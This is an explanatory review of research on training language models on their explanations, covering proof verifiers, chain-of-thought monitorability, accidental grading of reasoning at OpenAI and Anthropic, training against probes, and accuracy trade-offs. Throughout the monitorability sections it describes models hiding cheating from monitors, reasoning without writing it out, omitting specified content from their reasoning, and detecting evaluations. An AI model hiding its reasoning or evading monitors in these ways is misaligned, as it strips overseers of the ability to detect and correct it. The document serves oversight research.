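Open-ended answers make it harder to define what counts as an unchanged prediction. "New York", "It's New York" and a paragraph that reaches the same conclusion are different outputs that give the same answer, and recognising this usually takes another language model. Models also often sample words at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Current verifiers already struggle with image networks far smaller than a modern language model.

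A weaker guarantee is available for questions with short answers. Suppose a program generates random sensible versions of the Rome question that all contain the user's remark, and the model answers "New York" to 300 of them in a row. We can then be 95% confident that the remark produces this answer at least 99% of the time. This makes the remark a probabilistic sufficient reason for the answer, and the test requires no access to the model's internals. However, the guarantee covers only the kinds of question that the program generates, and it doesn't rule out rare exceptions.

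### Models that prove their answers

A different formal criterion applies to the answer instead of the reason for it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is right. The verifier is a fixed program written by people, who can prove that it is complete and sound, whereas in prover-verifier games it is a trained network. Soundness means that, for every question and every prover, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability $s$.

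The model has only an average-case guarantee. Its verifiability is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a random question. A model with verifiability $\beta$ answers correctly with probability at least $\beta - s$. More usefully, a user can run the verifier on a single answer instead of relying on the model's average accuracy.

Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2, because

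$$3 \times 30 - 2 \times 42 = 6.$$

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 6. Since 6 itself divides both, it is their greatest common divisor. The verifier needs only simple arithmetic, and no false proof can pass, so $s = 0$.

A very small language model (6.3 million parameters) was trained in several ways. Transcript learning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers with valid proofs. An annotated version adds intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor, to the training proofs. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts its proof.

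| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to write proofs lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. The gap between the columns shows that finding an answer and proving it are separate skills. The proof guarantees that 6 is correct, but it doesn't explain how the model found 6, because it comes after the answer.

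The method needs a verifier for each kind of task, and Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for their one task. In mathematics, a general proof checker such as Lean can cover many problems. For software, a proof can show that code meets a written specification, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) examines how to train models on a verifier's feedback about such proofs. But nobody has a complete formal definition of a correct answer to questions such as whether medical advice is appropriate for a patient.

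Using a language model as the verifier would cover more questions but lose the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that such a verifier may reject good arguments and accept flawed ones on subjects near the limit of its competence. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that a trained verifier can have a soundness guarantee under certain assumptions, including a finite set of permitted reasoning steps. Even then, the guarantee covers most but not all problems from a given distribution.

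Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now common, and Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their verifier-feedback method with a KL penalty. In many such systems, however, the verifier compares the output with a stored answer. This is enough for training, but users cannot check the answer to a new question this way.

These rewards also assess answers rather than explanations. No published method appears to use a formally proved property of an explanation as the reward in RLHF or as the preference label in DPO. *RewardExplainer* comes close, because it ranks explanations higher if they pass counterfactual tests on a reward model. But each test covers only a couple of edits, so an explanation that passes could still fail on others.

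## Training on explanations that are also used for oversight

A chain of thought or a probe's reading is evidence about a model only while it depends on what the model is doing, and training on it can weaken that dependence. Proofs are among the few explanations that avoid this problem, because a proof that passes a sound verifier is valid no matter how developers trained the model that wrote it.

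Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 10,000 tasks and its reasoning reveals the cheating in 80 of them. A monitor, usually another language model that reads the reasoning, raises 80 alarms. The developers then penalise reasoning that reveals cheating, and the number of alarms falls to 10. The model may now cheat on only 12 or 13 tasks and still reveal it about 80% of the time, or it may still cheat on 100 tasks and reveal it in only 10. This kind of training can teach a model to hide its cheating instead of being honest, and the number of alarms would be the same either way.

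The objection is weak when nobody uses the explanation for oversight. For example, a bookshop that rewards a model for livelier recommendations loses no safeguard. But many methods for making reasoning more faithful or legible train on the text that monitors read.

### The policy on grading reasoning

OpenAI's policy is not to grade the chain of thought (CoT) during training. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker described an "ongoing commitment to not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs" of the company's most advanced reasoning models.

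In reinforcement learning, a model responds to a prompt $x$ with reasoning $c$ and an answer $a$. If the grader sees both the reasoning and the answer, the reward is $r(x, c, a)$. Under OpenAI's policy, the grader sees only the answer and the prompt, so the reward is $r(x, a)$. Training still changes the reasoning, because reasoning that leads to well-graded answers becomes more likely, but two chains of thought that lead to the same answer earn the same reward. The language reward in DeepSeek-R1 would violate this policy because it scores the chain of thought itself.

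OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect informative reasoning under the policy. The model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good, and training favours reasoning that helps it reach the answer.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It had run an automated system for detecting such errors on past training and found that some graders had access to the chain of thought. The safety nonprofit Redwood Research saw a draft of the disclosure and discussed it with OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored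 1.5% of the samples.

OpenAI looked for damage in two main ways. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found that the two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read it and had slightly different prompts. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour and other properties of a model's behaviour. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score. It concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

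Redwood mostly agreed, estimating that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. Its remaining doubts are about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss a case where access to the reasoning changed 1% of the grades. That would amount to 1% of 1.5%, or 0.015% of all samples. If the whole training run had ten trillion tokens, as Redwood suggests it might have, 0.015% would be 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than in almost any research on how quickly such training damages monitorability.

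OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. These didn't substantially change the properties it measured, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties, but doubted that it covered rare statements, such as an occasional mention of a goal that the developers would object to. It put the chance that the accident had suppressed such statements at about 3%. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, but the developers would have lost early evidence about the model's goals.

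Part of this assessment depends on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but it did not publish evidence for some claims. Redwood says the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases:

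- A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.
- Opus 4's reasoning was also open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided clearly whether to avoid this.

Redwood argues that simple checks would have caught the largest error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that an audit of 100 random samples finds none of them is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. The same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A counterfactual test of the grader is more sensitive. Developers change only the reasoning in a transcript and see whether the reward changes.

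Redwood does not think this carelessness is typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later disclosed that its policy had failed, so even well-informed outsiders had been unable to detect the failure.

### Monitorability under ordinary training

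The policy is useful only if reasoning stays informative when nobody grades it. OpenAI tested this in 2025 with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, in which a monitor has to work out something about a model's behaviour. Some evaluations plant a hint and check whether the reasoning shows why the answer changed, as one could with the user's remark in the Rome question. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the rest, it has to identify measurable properties of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

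The score, as Baker and colleagues define it in *Monitoring Monitorability*, is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

This score is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts use. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest attempts scores 0.72. In April 2026, OpenAI published the evaluations that don't depend on private or restricted data, along with code for computing the score.

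In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could see the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. One exception was a test of whether models reveal that they are deferring to a user, where monitorability was very low. This is the same failure as in the Rome example, so monitorability can be good on average but poor in a case that matters to users.

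OpenAI then tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. OpenAI concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but warned that two runs provide little evidence and that much larger ones might behave differently. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning with checkable answers, also found that the change in monitorability depends on how difficult the training and test problems are.

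The outlook had worsened by September 2026, when OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra wrote out less of its reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI said this was unintentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes the argument that followed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood called the model's apparent ability to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" extremely concerning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability". In July 2025, Pachocki and about 40 researchers in total had asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

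In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) revised OpenAI's earlier view in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and how well models can control the content of the reasoning they do write. Models that were better at predicting text before fine-tuning could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect proxies, since a model may have an ability without using it to avoid a monitor. But Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

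The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news article about the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out a solution, compared with about six minutes for earlier models.

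Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models do this without instructions. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test, which makes it harder to infer ordinary behaviour from test results. AISI still regards monitoring as useful, especially when misbehaviour is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

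Reasoning can become less informative even when developers keep it out of the reward. Redwood points to two other causes. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning. Training on answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both. Greenblatt suspects that this second effect, rather than accidental grading of the reasoning, is the main reason Anthropic's models seem to write out less of their thinking than OpenAI's. Redwood warns outside critics and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. That seems right, but these other causes don't justify putting direct training pressure on the reasoning as well.

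### The dispute over internal signals

A similar dispute concerns training on probes, SAE features and other tools that read a model's activations. Machine learning researchers keep a held-out test set that they never train on, because a score on training data is a poor measure of performance on new cases. Critics of training on internal signals want to hold out interpretability tools in the same way, because a probe that has had no part in training is a more independent check on whether a model is deceptive. Some critics call training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". They worry especially that the leading AI companies will use it to make their models more capable, and so make the tools they need for auditing unreliable.

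Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this is a reason to be cautious when training the most advanced models, but not to avoid the research. All training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what developers want. By convention, developers train on behaviour, try not to train on reasoning, and mostly ignore internal signals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to rule out training on internals, because its effects are an empirical question. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internal signals, such as acting well for the right reasons and not only because someone is watching.

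Nanda expects these methods to work best when the model has another way to fit the data, as in concept ablation fine-tuning. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes than about methods that leave the probe fixed.

The value of the held-out test is also uncertain. Nanda doesn't yet trust any lie detector based on a model's activations, and considers the use of interpretability in safety assessments experimental. If the tools prove unreliable, keeping them out of training protects less than critics suppose. But the tools may improve, and developers would then want models that had not been trained against them.

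The two sides also disagree about how soon this will matter. Nanda expects leading companies to adopt such methods only for a large benefit, because changing their training systems is troublesome and risky. Critics reply that a company could add a probe's score to its rewards in a few days. The critics' view seems more plausible for simple probes, since reinforcement learning already combines rewards from many sources, so research on these methods could affect commercial training sooner than Nanda expects.

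Goodfire makes a broader case for using interpretability tools in training. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, hoping their tests catch everything important. But models also learn unintended things from any dataset. Goodfire wants to identify what a model would learn from each example and let developers accept some of it and reject the rest. Developers could then give feedback in words, which carries more information than a single score.

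*Features as Rewards* is Goodfire's best evidence that a probe can stay accurate through such training. But the false claims in its experiments were mostly factual errors, so the result may not extend to deliberate deception.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* addresses the critics' concern more directly, by training models against deception detectors on programming tasks where cheating arises naturally. The results were mixed, but a large enough detector penalty combined with a strong enough KL penalty could produce honest models. Deception detectors can therefore be useful in training, at least on tasks of this kind, but a developer who trains with one still needs another way to check whether the model has become honest.

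### Combining training with oversight

One option is to train the model on a separate report and not on its reasoning. OpenAI introduced such reports, called confessions, in 2025. After answering, the model reports whether it followed its instructions, and a grader scores the report only for honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so the model has less incentive to deny it.

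OpenAI's monitorability evaluations provide some indirect evidence on this idea. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question than when they could read only its reply, and OpenAI infers that models are not forthcoming in what they tell users. This shows why training on reports might be worthwhile, but also that an untrained report is a poor substitute for reasoning. OpenAI considered the follow-up questions similar in spirit to confessions and was still comparing the two.

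Cheah and colleagues also rewarded only what the model wrote after its answer, and transfer to new kinds of influence was weak in their experiments. Graded reports may likewise be reliable only for violations similar to those the grader could check.

An advantage of training on reports is that developers can still compare them with the ungraded reasoning. Suppose that the reasoning reveals cheating on 80 tasks, the model admits cheating in its reports on 50, and 40 tasks appear in both groups. The reports then cover half of the cases found in the reasoning. If the two sources were independent, they would also cover about half of all cases, and the total would be about $80 \times 50 / 40 = 100$ tasks. But the same model writes both, and a case missing from one is probably more likely to be missing from the other, so the true total would be higher. Training on reports could also change the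 reasoning, just as training on answers can, so developers would need to measure monitorability before and after training.

Another option is to reward accurate disclosure instead of good conduct, so that a model receives the reward even when it discloses its own violation. Counterfactual Simulation Training uses this approach, but its gains on planted cues hardly extended to other influences.

Disclosure rewards also need an independent check on what the model discloses. No such check exists for a motive that nobody suspects, which is where untrained reasoning would be most valuable. The method is also supposed to remove the incentive to hide violations, but developers would bring that incentive back if they penalised the model whenever it disclosed one.

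Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a test before release can be slow and thorough. Probes or sparse autoencoders could therefore guide training, while activation oracles and automated investigators could be used to examine the finished model. Goodfire calls this and other solutions hypothetical, and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. It also concedes that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent the test can be.

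The reserved tools would also have to be good enough to find problems. Activation oracles did not help predictors in the CHIVE experiments, so a clean result from one would be only weak reassurance. They have done better on behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, which suggests a way to test Goodfire's proposal. Researchers could plant a known fault, train against it with one tool, and measure by experiment how much of the fault remains. They could then check whether the reserved tool finds what is left.

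## What explanation criteria cost in accuracy

Developers who decide that it is safe to train on explanations still need to know how the training affects the accuracy of the answers. Most papers on these methods report little or no loss of accuracy, a few report large losses, and some report gains.

### Why accuracy can fall or rise

An explanation term can't improve the best achievable training loss on the task. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ alone, and $\theta_\lambda$ the parameters that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$. Then

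$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta_0) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta_\lambda),$$

because no parameters have a lower task loss than $\theta_0$. The difference may be tiny, since a large network can reach almost the same loss in many ways, and some of them may also satisfy the criterion.

The conflict, if there is one, arises in the individual updates. Write $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{expl}}$ for the gradients of the two losses, which point in the direction where each loss rises fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the task loss by about

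$$-\eta\big(\lVert g_{\text{task}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{expl}}\big).$$

The explanation term speeds up learning of the task if its gradient points in a similar direction to the task gradient, $g_{\text{task}}$. If the two gradients point in opposing directions and $\lambda$ is large enough, the step makes the answers worse. This happens more easily late in training, when $g_{\text{task}}$ is small.

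However, users care about accuracy on new questions rather than training loss, and an explanation term can improve that accuracy. It can act as regularisation, as the scrambled explanations did for conversation ratings. It can also supply extra information. Radiologists' labels for bone spurs and joint space describe an X-ray in more detail than the arthritis grade does, which may be why some of the concept bottleneck models made smaller errors than the ordinary one.

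Another possible benefit is consistency between reasoning and answers. In the FaithMATE experiments by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B had to choose a good way to improve health, given that rest is good for health. It correctly chose a spa trip, even though it had reasoned that spas mainly offer beauty treatments and stress relief, which might not improve general health. After training, it reasoned that a spa trip involves rest. When a model's answers follow from its reasoning, their accuracy depends more on how good the reasoning is, which can help or hurt.

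### A worked example

Suppose training can produce five models. The last four columns of the table give the share of wrong answers plus $\lambda$ times the share of unfaithful explanations. Training selects the model with the lowest total, shown in bold.

| Model | Wrong answers | Unfaithful explanations | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | **0.100** | 0.160 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
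| B | 11% | 30% | 0.110 | **0.140** | 0.260 | 0.410 |
| C | 14% | 15% | 0.140 | 0.155 | **0.215** | 0.290 |
| D | 22% | 5% | 0.220 | 0.225 | 0.245 | **0.270** |
| E | 13% | 40% | 0.130 | 0.170 | 0.330 | 0.530 |

Models A to D form a frontier, which means that no available model beats any of them on both measures. Along this frontier, accuracy falls faster as explanations become more faithful. Reducing unfaithful explanations from 60% to 30% lowers accuracy by one percentage point, while reducing them from 15% to 5% lowers it by eight. Researchers would therefore report a negligible loss if they tried only $\lambda = 0.1$, but a 12-point loss if they tried only $\lambda = 1$.

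Model E is off the frontier because B is better on both measures. A team that started from E, perhaps because it had not trained its ordinary model very well, could move to B and report that faithfulness had raised accuracy by two points. But more careful ordinary training could have produced A, which is more accurate than B.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without evidence. She criticised a diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The diagram's axes have no units, and it isn't based on data.

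Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, a model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Entering so many factors also leads to errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing mistake, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

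Interpretable models can also help people improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. The flaw that Bhalla and colleagues found in the Dolci preference data is a similar case for language models.

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields because a finite dataset usually allows many different models that are almost as accurate as the best one. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand, though she admits that finding it can be computationally hard.

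The best reply for language models is that text has no ready-made features, such as age or number of arrests, so a language model has to construct its own, and it needs a great many. Larger models also keep getting better at predicting text, so a model simple enough to read would probably fall outside the set of nearly optimal ones. Rudin limits her claim about simple classifiers to structured data with meaningful features. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and are about as accurate as ordinary networks, but these networks still only choose from a fixed list of classes.

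Her argument also concerns models that people can understand directly, whereas many methods for training explanations change what the model writes and leave it as complicated as before. A model doesn't need a simpler network to write an explanation such as "I chose New York because you seemed sure". A loss of accuracy is therefore easier to avoid when the criterion applies only to the model's explanation than when it restricts how the model computes its answer.

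Sparsity is a restriction of that second kind. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors accept that making a model sparser almost always reduces its accuracy, especially when the model is very small, but they see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in language models. They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they lowered the number kept as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. They trained from scratch, so their results don't show how much accuracy an existing model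 would lose if it were fine-tuned this way.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance above a set level. The fewer connections remained, the more interpretable they considered the model. The circuit that remained for the quotation mark task had nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and a later part of the model copies the type to the end of the string.

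Gao and colleagues found that their sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on ordinary text prediction. With the total number of weights fixed, greater sparsity made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off. Increasing a model's size while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made it both more capable and more interpretable.

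Small circuits are only a proxy for understanding, but some of them led to correct predictions. A circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. This happened, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

The main drawback of sparse models is that training and using them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. With equal computation, the loss of capability would be much larger than the frontier suggests. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Later work has done more to show that sparse models are interpretable than that they can be efficient. *Individual Parameters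 in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single non-zero weights have a recognisable role, far more than in dense models. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, it is still difficult to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Sparsity is cheaper to add to an existing model if it applies only to attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, set a limit on the loss instead of choosing a weight $\lambda$:

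$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) \le \tau.$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of active connections between tokens in layer $l$, and $\tau$ is the highest loss allowed. OLMo 7B kept 0.44% of its connections at a target loss of 2.29, up from an original loss of 2.25, which raises perplexity by about 4%. Draye and colleagues describe performance as preserved, and the model largely kept its benchmark scores. They report one value of $\tau$ for each model, so the results don't trace the frontier between sparsity and loss.

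### Measured changes in accuracy

The table lists results for the main methods of training on explanations. Changes are in percentage points, and "before" means the same model before training with that method.

| Source | What training optimised | Model | Task | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Answers followed by explanations | GPT-2 | Common sense | Training on answers | +7.8 |
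| Shi and colleagues | Labels followed by explanations | Qwen 7B | Chinese text tasks | Training on labels | −4.1 (+0.3 with separate averaging) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Explanations of known answers | 1B to 8B | Competition mathematics | GRPO | +5.1 to +18.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Readable, polite explanations | Qwen3 4B | Mortgage decisions for applicants | Before | −1.5 |
| Hase and Potts | Reasoning that predicts behaviour | gpt-oss-120b | Two-option questions | Before | Usually −1 to −2 |
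| Pres and colleagues | Descriptions that match behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | Before | Within about 2 |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Steps that affect the answer | Mistral 7B | School mathematics | Before | +7.6 |
| Admoni and colleagues | Matching attributions | Llama 3B and 8B | Multiple choice | Before | Within about 1 (down to −3.6 on new datasets) |
| *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* | Constructed faithful explanations | Tulu 2, two sizes | News topics | Before | −21.8 in the worst style |
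| Sun and colleagues, FaithMATE | Faithfulness metrics | 4B to 8B | OpenBookQA; LogiQA | Before | +6.3 to +7.8; +0.1 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Convincing a small verifier | GPT-4 family | School mathematics | Training on correctness | About −20 |
| Kim and Lee | Translation for a small verifier | Llama 2 7B | School mathematics | Solver alone | −0.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Reasoning a smaller model can finish | Qwen2.5 7B; Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | Training on correctness | +0.8; −5.0 |
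| Sun and colleagues, CB-LLM | Named concept layer | RoBERTa | Text classification | Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.6 to +0.3 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Probe scores for corrections | Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | Before | −2.0 |
| Bassan and colleagues | Sufficient subsets of the input | Text classifiers | Film reviews, sentence pairs | Ordinary training | −0.3 to −0.9 |
| Amit and colleagues | Answers with proofs | 6.3M parameters | Greatest common divisor | Training on answers | −1.0 |

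Methods that use explanations to teach the task improve accuracy the most over a model trained on answers. When the aim was legibility, named concepts, sufficiency or proof, most results were within about one point of that baseline, but Kirchner and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues with Llama, reported much larger losses.

### Why the results differ

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after training is a weak test of an explanation criterion's effect on accuracy, because training also gives the model practice on the task. In one FaithMATE run, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 79.2% to 99.0% after DPO on the truncation metric. DPO on the unlearning metric raised it by only 1.8 points, although both runs improved the metric they trained on. Much of the almost 20-point gain therefore probably came from something other than faithfulness, such as familiarity with the questions.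 A weak baseline, such as the ordinary prover-verifier game in Kim and Lee's experiments, can also make a method look better.

Most of these studies also report only one weight for the explanation criterion, so the accuracy loss they report may be smaller or larger than other weights would give. The loss also depends on how strict the criterion is. Sufficient Subset Training lost much more accuracy when its explanations had to withstand larger changes to the image.

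Multiple-choice questions can hide damage from training, because a model that no longer knows an answer can still guess it. If training made a model forget the answers to 4% of two-option questions like those of Hase and Potts, guessing would recover half of them and accuracy would fall by only two points. Researchers use such questions partly because many faithfulness metrics require a short answer that can visibly change. Sun and colleagues say their unlearning metric is hard to apply to mathematics and code, where suppressing a number or an operator in one step may disrupt unrelated calculations. So there is little evidence about how explanation criteria affect accuracy in the long, open-ended answers people often want from language models.

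Nearly all of the models are small, and the effect of size is uncertain. Hase and Potts found that Counterfactual Simulation Training raised the G-mean on unfamiliar cues from 35% to 61% for a 4B model and from 35% to 70% for a 235B model. Larger models may gain more faithfulness from the same training, but these results don't show whether they also lose less accuracy.

Some losses may be easy to avoid. Hase and Potts did not reward correct answers, and they suspect that rewarding them would remove the small drop in accuracy. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. In another experiment, their model scored 98.5% on science questions both before and after training, so accuracy didn't fall, but it had almost no room to improve.

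Concept bottlenecks can make accuracy look too good. The CB-LLM comes close to the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning only with its label-based correction. If class labels leak into the concepts as a result, some of that accuracy comes from weaker explanations.

Accuracy figures also leave out the computation needed to score explanations. Scoring FaithMATE's 40 chains of thought for a single training question would take more than 13 hours on one processor with the unlearning metric, but less than two seconds with blanking. For their LIME scores, Admoni and colleagues ran the model on 500 altered inputs for the answer and 500 for each of five explanations, or about 3,000 runs per question. Developers could have used that computation to improve the answers. Other criteria are cheap to apply. For example, a small version of Counterfactual Simulation Training costs about $6 and takes two and a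 half hours.

### What a fair comparison requires

The fairest baseline is the same starting model, trained to answer the same questions correctly. It should receive as much computation and tuning as the explanation method, including the computation used for that method's metric. A second baseline should be trained on randomly chosen explanations, to separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of extra text. If the explanation method rewards correct answers, both baselines should too.

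Researchers should then vary the weight or the limit and plot the resulting frontier. They can use it to compare accuracy at equal explanation quality, or explanations at equal accuracy, as Gao and colleagues compare circuits at equal loss. They should score explanations with a test that was not used in training or, for named concepts, with human labels.

The test sets also have to be large enough to detect small changes in accuracy. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points in either direction, which is larger than many of the changes in the table. Kim and Lee's loss of 0.1 points is one question out of 1,024. Comparing the two models question by question gives a more precise estimate because it removes the variation in question difficulty. At least some of the questions should be open-ended and difficult enough that the original model often fails.

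Rudin would add that testing on a fixed dataset doesn't measure one of the main benefits of interpretability, helping people find and correct errors. To measure this, researchers could give two teams the same model, data and budget, let only one team use the explanations, and compare the accuracy of their models after several rounds of correction.
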